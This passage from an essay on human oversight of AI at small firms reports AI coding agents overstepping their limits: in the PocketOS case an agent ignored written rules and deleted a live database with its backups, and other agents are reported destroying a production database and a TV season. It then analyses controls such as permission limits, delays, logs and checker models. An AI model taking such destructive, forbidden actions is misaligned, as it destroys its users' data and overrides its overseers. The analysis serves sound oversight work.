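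A conflict of interest explains little of this. Crane gained nothing from the deletion and could have lost customers who had been with the company for five years. He had also taken precautions. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. But these rules were only text for the model to read, and the software didn't block commands that broke them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but the list is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the event.

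Commercial pressure may have contributed indirectly. Crane told Leib that companies using these tools were "moving at lightning speed" and that he had thought his own company was protected. An owner who profits from speed has a reason not to spend an afternoon checking whether her company is protected.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. He writes that Railway offered no narrower permissions and gave no warning that this token could delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose. Neither side is a neutral witness, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. They agree that the token gave access to everything in the account and that a deletion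 requested by a program took effect at once. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

### What a second person could have stopped

| What went wrong | Could a second person have prevented it? | Could a technical limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A token for a minor task gave access to the whole account | Perhaps, if they had checked what it could do | Yes, a token that could only manage web addresses |
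| The agent sent the command to delete | No, there was no time | Yes, a token with no right to delete |
| Railway carried out the command at once | Only if Railway had waited for their approval | Yes, a delay |
| The backups were in the same volume | Yes, by trying to restore the data from somewhere else | Yes, automatic copies to another company |

A second person would have been most useful weeks earlier. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a colleague who tried to restore the database from an outside copy would have found no recent one. Once the agent had the token, nobody could have reacted in time, even with the switch that lets OpenAI stop a research model within 35 seconds.

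One of these limits was outside PocketOS's control. Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, 11 days earlier, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent (Railway, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs only after Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views. A small firm therefore depends on its suppliers' safeguards and has little power to improve them.

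The problem persists with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. An unsupervised agent also reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. These reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because uneventful weeks don't make the news.

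### How other fields treat firms too small to split duties

American stockbrokers face this problem whenever one person runs the whole firm. *3110. Supervision*, a rule of the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to the people they supervise, or letting those people decide their pay or continued employment. A firm may make an exception if its size, or the supervisor's position in it, makes compliance impossible. It must document why compliance is impossible and how its arrangements still amount to reasonable supervision.

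FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the regulator expects mainly sole proprietors and very senior executives to use this exception. Firms that use it must still have procedures to limit the effect of conflicts of interest, including those arising from how much revenue the supervised person brings in, though they need not eliminate every conflict. A firm need not notify FINRA that it is using the exception, so FINRA may not see the firm's written reasons until an inspector asks for them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* also tells larger firms to carry out focused reviews of one-person supervisory offices.

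European law on medical devices lets small manufacturers rely on someone from outside the firm. Under Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), every manufacturer needs a qualified person responsible for making sure that it checks its devices before release and reports serious incidents. Larger manufacturers must have this person on staff, while small ones need only have them "permanently and continuously at their disposal". The firm may not put the person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly, even if they are not an employee.

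According to *Guidance on Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* (2019) from the MDCG, a group of national experts, a firm with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million can hire the person responsible for regulatory compliance from an outside company. The contract must guarantee that person's availability. BSI's *Manufacturers who need to appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)* suggests naming a deputy, or requiring notice if the person will be unreachable for more than two business days. Some manufacturers have a separate legal representative in the EU, who also needs a qualified person. Under the MDCG guidance, a small manufacturer may not hire its own from the outside company that supplies the representative's, because the second check would then add little.

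This arrangement gives a small firm expertise, but a change in the law may soon weaken it. Under a December 2025 proposal, small manufacturers would only need "access" to a qualified person (UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*). A committee of the European Parliament has since approved a version that keeps most of the proposal (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Article 15 also does not stop a qualified owner from taking the role herself.

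American investment advisers must appoint a chief compliance officer, who may also own the firm. In a November 2020 alert, examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission described compliance officers who had so many other duties that they did not seem to spend enough time on compliance. Some firms said they had carried out their annual compliance review but could not produce evidence of it. The examiners did not report how common these problems were, or whether compliance officers who owned their firms did worse than those who were employees.

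VinciWorks' *When regulators come for the compliance officer* describes the case of One Thousand & One Voices Management, where the compliance officer was also the founder, chief executive and sole owner. The firm charged the funds it managed for expenses that benefited him personally. One case can't show that owners usually abuse the role, but an owner who is also the compliance officer decides whether their own expenses are proper.

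The EU AI Act eases some requirements for small firms, but not human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it lets small developers submit simpler technical documents and gives them priority in official testing schemes. The smallest firms can also use a simpler quality management system. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. A lender with a turnover of €480,000 would therefore pay at most €14,400.

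The Act requires a three-person lender to assign a competent overseer, just as it requires a bank to, and the owner can fill the role herself. Unlike FINRA, the Act does not require her to document why nobody else could do it or how she will make up for not having a second person.

### Limits, delays and logs

A firm that can't split duties between people can use a compensating control, which is a safeguard that makes up for the lack of separation. The one PocketOS most obviously lacked was a limit on what the agent could do. Such limits work even if nobody notices the fault. A token for managing web addresses doesn't need permission to delete data, and an AI system that recommends loans doesn't need access to the firm's bank account.

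A spending limit also caps losses. If a lender lets a system lend no more than €16,000 a day and someone examines the results every five working days, a fault can put at most €80,000 at risk before a person sees it. But whoever sets a limit can usually raise it, and the owner has most reason to do so on a busy day, when a faulty system may be causing the extra business. The limit is therefore safer if the firm's bank enforces it and requires two signatures to change it.

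A delay before irreversible actions gives people time to notice a mistake, but small firms should count it in working days because nobody may check their systems over a weekend. The agent deleted PocketOS's data on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay would have saved the data, because Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes. At a firm that didn't check its systems until Monday morning, the same delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon, before anyone noticed the mistake.

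Crane also wants destructive commands to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This restores a second check just before the command runs. It works best for rare actions, because an owner who receives 40 such messages a day will soon approve them without reading them.

Logs make later checks possible, as the European bank's record of every rating attempt did, though they don't prevent bad decisions at the time. An AI lender's log should record each decision, each change to a limit and each repeated test. It should be kept in an account that neither the owner nor the AI system can edit, for the same reason that backups should not be kept on the volume they protect. Storing the log costs very little, but finding someone with no share in the profits to read it is expensive.

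### Reviewers, insurers and complaints

A small firm can have a part-time outside reviewer check a sample of the system's decisions, though a reviewer who visits four times a year cannot stop a fast failure. Following the model of the medical device rules, the contract should specify the reviewer's qualifications and how quickly the firm can reach them, and should protect them from being penalised for what they find. It should also let the reviewer report a serious problem to someone outside the firm. The owner will normally choose and pay the reviewer, an arrangement that gave Gujarat's factories lenient auditors, so it would be better for a trade association to assign reviewers to its members.

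An insurer has its own money at stake and earns nothing extra when the AI system makes more loans. It could refuse to pay for lost data unless the firm kept backups with another company, and an owner who ignores advice may still obey a condition like that. But insurance can make the owner less careful. In the earlier model, she follows the evidence only if she bears at least about 29% of a loss, and a policy that paid 80% of every loss would leave her with only 20%. A large excess, the part of each claim the firm pays itself, would help. The insurer also has little reason to look for loans wrongly refused, because few refused applicants sue.

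Complaints are one of the few signs of wrongful refusals, and the owner has a reason to dismiss them. If every refusal letter also gives the address of a third party, such as the outside reviewer, that person can look for patterns in the complaints. A busy owner may think little of complaints from four workers at the same cannery in one month, but a reviewer can ask to see every refusal of an applicant who works there. This control is cheap but misses most errors, because many people who are wrongly turned down blame themselves or apply elsewhere.

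### A second AI model as checker

A small firm can pay a few euros a month for a second AI model to check every decision, but this helps less when both models make the same mistakes, as they often do. In one panel of nine AI judges, shared errors made the nine votes worth about two independent ones.

That result gives a rough idea of what one extra model adds. If all the judges' errors are equally correlated, n judges are worth

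n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes, where r is the correlation between any two of them. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. Two judges would then be worth 1.4 votes, so the second model adds less than half of what an independent checker would.

Suppose the system and the model checking it each get 10% of loan applications wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of applications, and the checker would miss one in ten of the system's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.44, both would be wrong on about 5%, and the checker would miss about half of the system's mistakes. The nine judges were not assessing loans, so the correlation here could be higher or lower. The firm can reduce the correlation by choosing a checker from another developer and giving it information the system did not have, such as bank statements.

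A model that checks another's work may also be biased towards work like its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Those tests used tasks from Epoch AI's own research, but the finding is a reason not to let a model settle disagreements between the lending system and a loan officer. A checking model is more useful for picking out files that a person should read. Agreement between the two models is much weaker evidence that a decision is sound than the firm might think.

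### A three-person lender

Suppose an owner, a loan officer and a bookkeeper run a firm that lends to households. It receives 200 applications a month, approves half of them, lends €2,000 at a time and keeps its loans. Each loan brings in €400 in fees and interest, for a total of €480,000 a year. A person needs 30 minutes to decide on an application, so deciding on all of them takes 100 hours a month.

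A hypothetical small lender buys an AI system that reads each loan application and recommends approval or refusal. The lender keeps a person involved in every refusal because its accounts will eventually show a bad loan but not a wrongful refusal.

| Control | Who operates it | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system can read applications and write recommendations, but can't move money or delete files | The owner sets it up; the reviewer checks it | A day at the start |
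| The bank blocks payouts above €16,000 a day unless two people sign | The firm's bank | An hour at the start |
| Each approved loan waits one working day before payout | The bookkeeper | 5 hours a month |
| A person decides 20 random applications before seeing the system's answer | The loan officer | 10 hours a month |
| A person reads all other refusals before the letters go out | The loan officer | 15 hours a month |
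| A second model from another developer flags disagreements | The loan officer | 2 hours and €20 a month |
| An outside account stores logs and backups | The reviewer controls the password | €20 a month |
| Someone restores the database from the outside backup | The bookkeeper | 1 hour every three months |
| The system stops if nine or more of a month's 100 new borrowers miss their first payment | The owner; the reviewer must agree to a restart | 2 hours a month |
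| An outsider reads 60 refused files, the log and any changes to limits | The reviewer | 8 hours every three months, €3,200 a year |
| An outsider receives a copy of every complaint | The reviewer | 1 hour a month, €1,200 a year |
| Insurance requires the outside backups | The insurer | €1,500 a year |

The controls take about 34 hours of staff time a month, so the system still saves about 66 of the original 100 hours. They cost almost €6,400 a year, or 1.3% of the firm's income.

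The payout limit allows eight average-sized loans a day, and the firm normally makes five. If a fault made the system approve all ten of a day's applicants, the bank would block the last two payments and the bookkeeper would find out the same morning. The loan officer and the bookkeeper both depend on the owner for their jobs, so they are better at catching her mistakes than at resisting her wishes. That is why the bank enforces the payout limit and the reviewer controls the log.

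The rule on missed payments works more slowly. If 4% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, chance alone would trigger a halt about once in four years, which is tolerable. But if a fault doubled the rate to 8%, the rule would have only about a 41% chance of triggering a halt in any given month. The firm would have a 79% chance of catching the fault within three months, by which time it would have made 300 loans. A large bank would detect the same change within days.

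The reviewer's sample has similar limits. The firm refuses about 300 people in three months. If 15 of those refusals are wrong, a random sample of 60 files will almost certainly include at least one. But a reviewer who recognises only 40% of the wrong refusals has about a 70% chance of finding any. That chance falls to about 22% if only three refusals are wrong. The sample can therefore reveal a widespread fault but not protect an individual applicant, who depends mainly on the loan officer's ten-minute review of the file.

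### Remaining risks and when not to use the system

The owner can still remove most of these controls. She can end the reviewer's contract, tell the loan officer to stop spending time on refusals, or buy a different system without them. Writing the controls into the terms of the firm's own bank loan would make that harder, since the bank could demand its money back if she removed them. But the bank cares mainly about repayment, so it might enforce the payout limit strictly and ignore whether anyone reads the refused files.

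Unfair treatment of a small group could also continue for years. If the firm receives five applications a month from seasonal workers, it will need a long time to tell an unfair system from an unlucky run of refusals. The developer, or an outside body that collects results from many lenders, could detect the problem much sooner. The developer could also change the model without telling the firm, and then months of reassuring results would no longer apply.

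A small firm should not use an AI system if the developer won't give notice of changes, provide a record of individual decisions or let the firm switch it off. The firm should also not let the system take any action that the firm can't delay or reverse. This rules out giving an agent full access to the customer database, even if the model is very good.

The firm should also stop using the system if nobody there can do the work without it. The loan officer's 20 blind decisions a month keep her in practice. If she leaves, the owner must be able to take over or hire someone before the next batch of refusals goes out. Since November 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit directive has let applicants ask for a person to review an automated assessment of their creditworthiness, and a firm that only repeats the system's answer is not giving them that review.

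Some firms are too small for the system to justify its controls. With 40 applications a month instead of 200, deciding them all by hand would take 20 hours, and the controls would take almost 13. The firm would save about seven hours a month but spend more than €500 on the outside controls, or over €70 per hour saved, before paying for the system itself. An owner tempted to keep the system and drop the controls would do better to read the applications herself.
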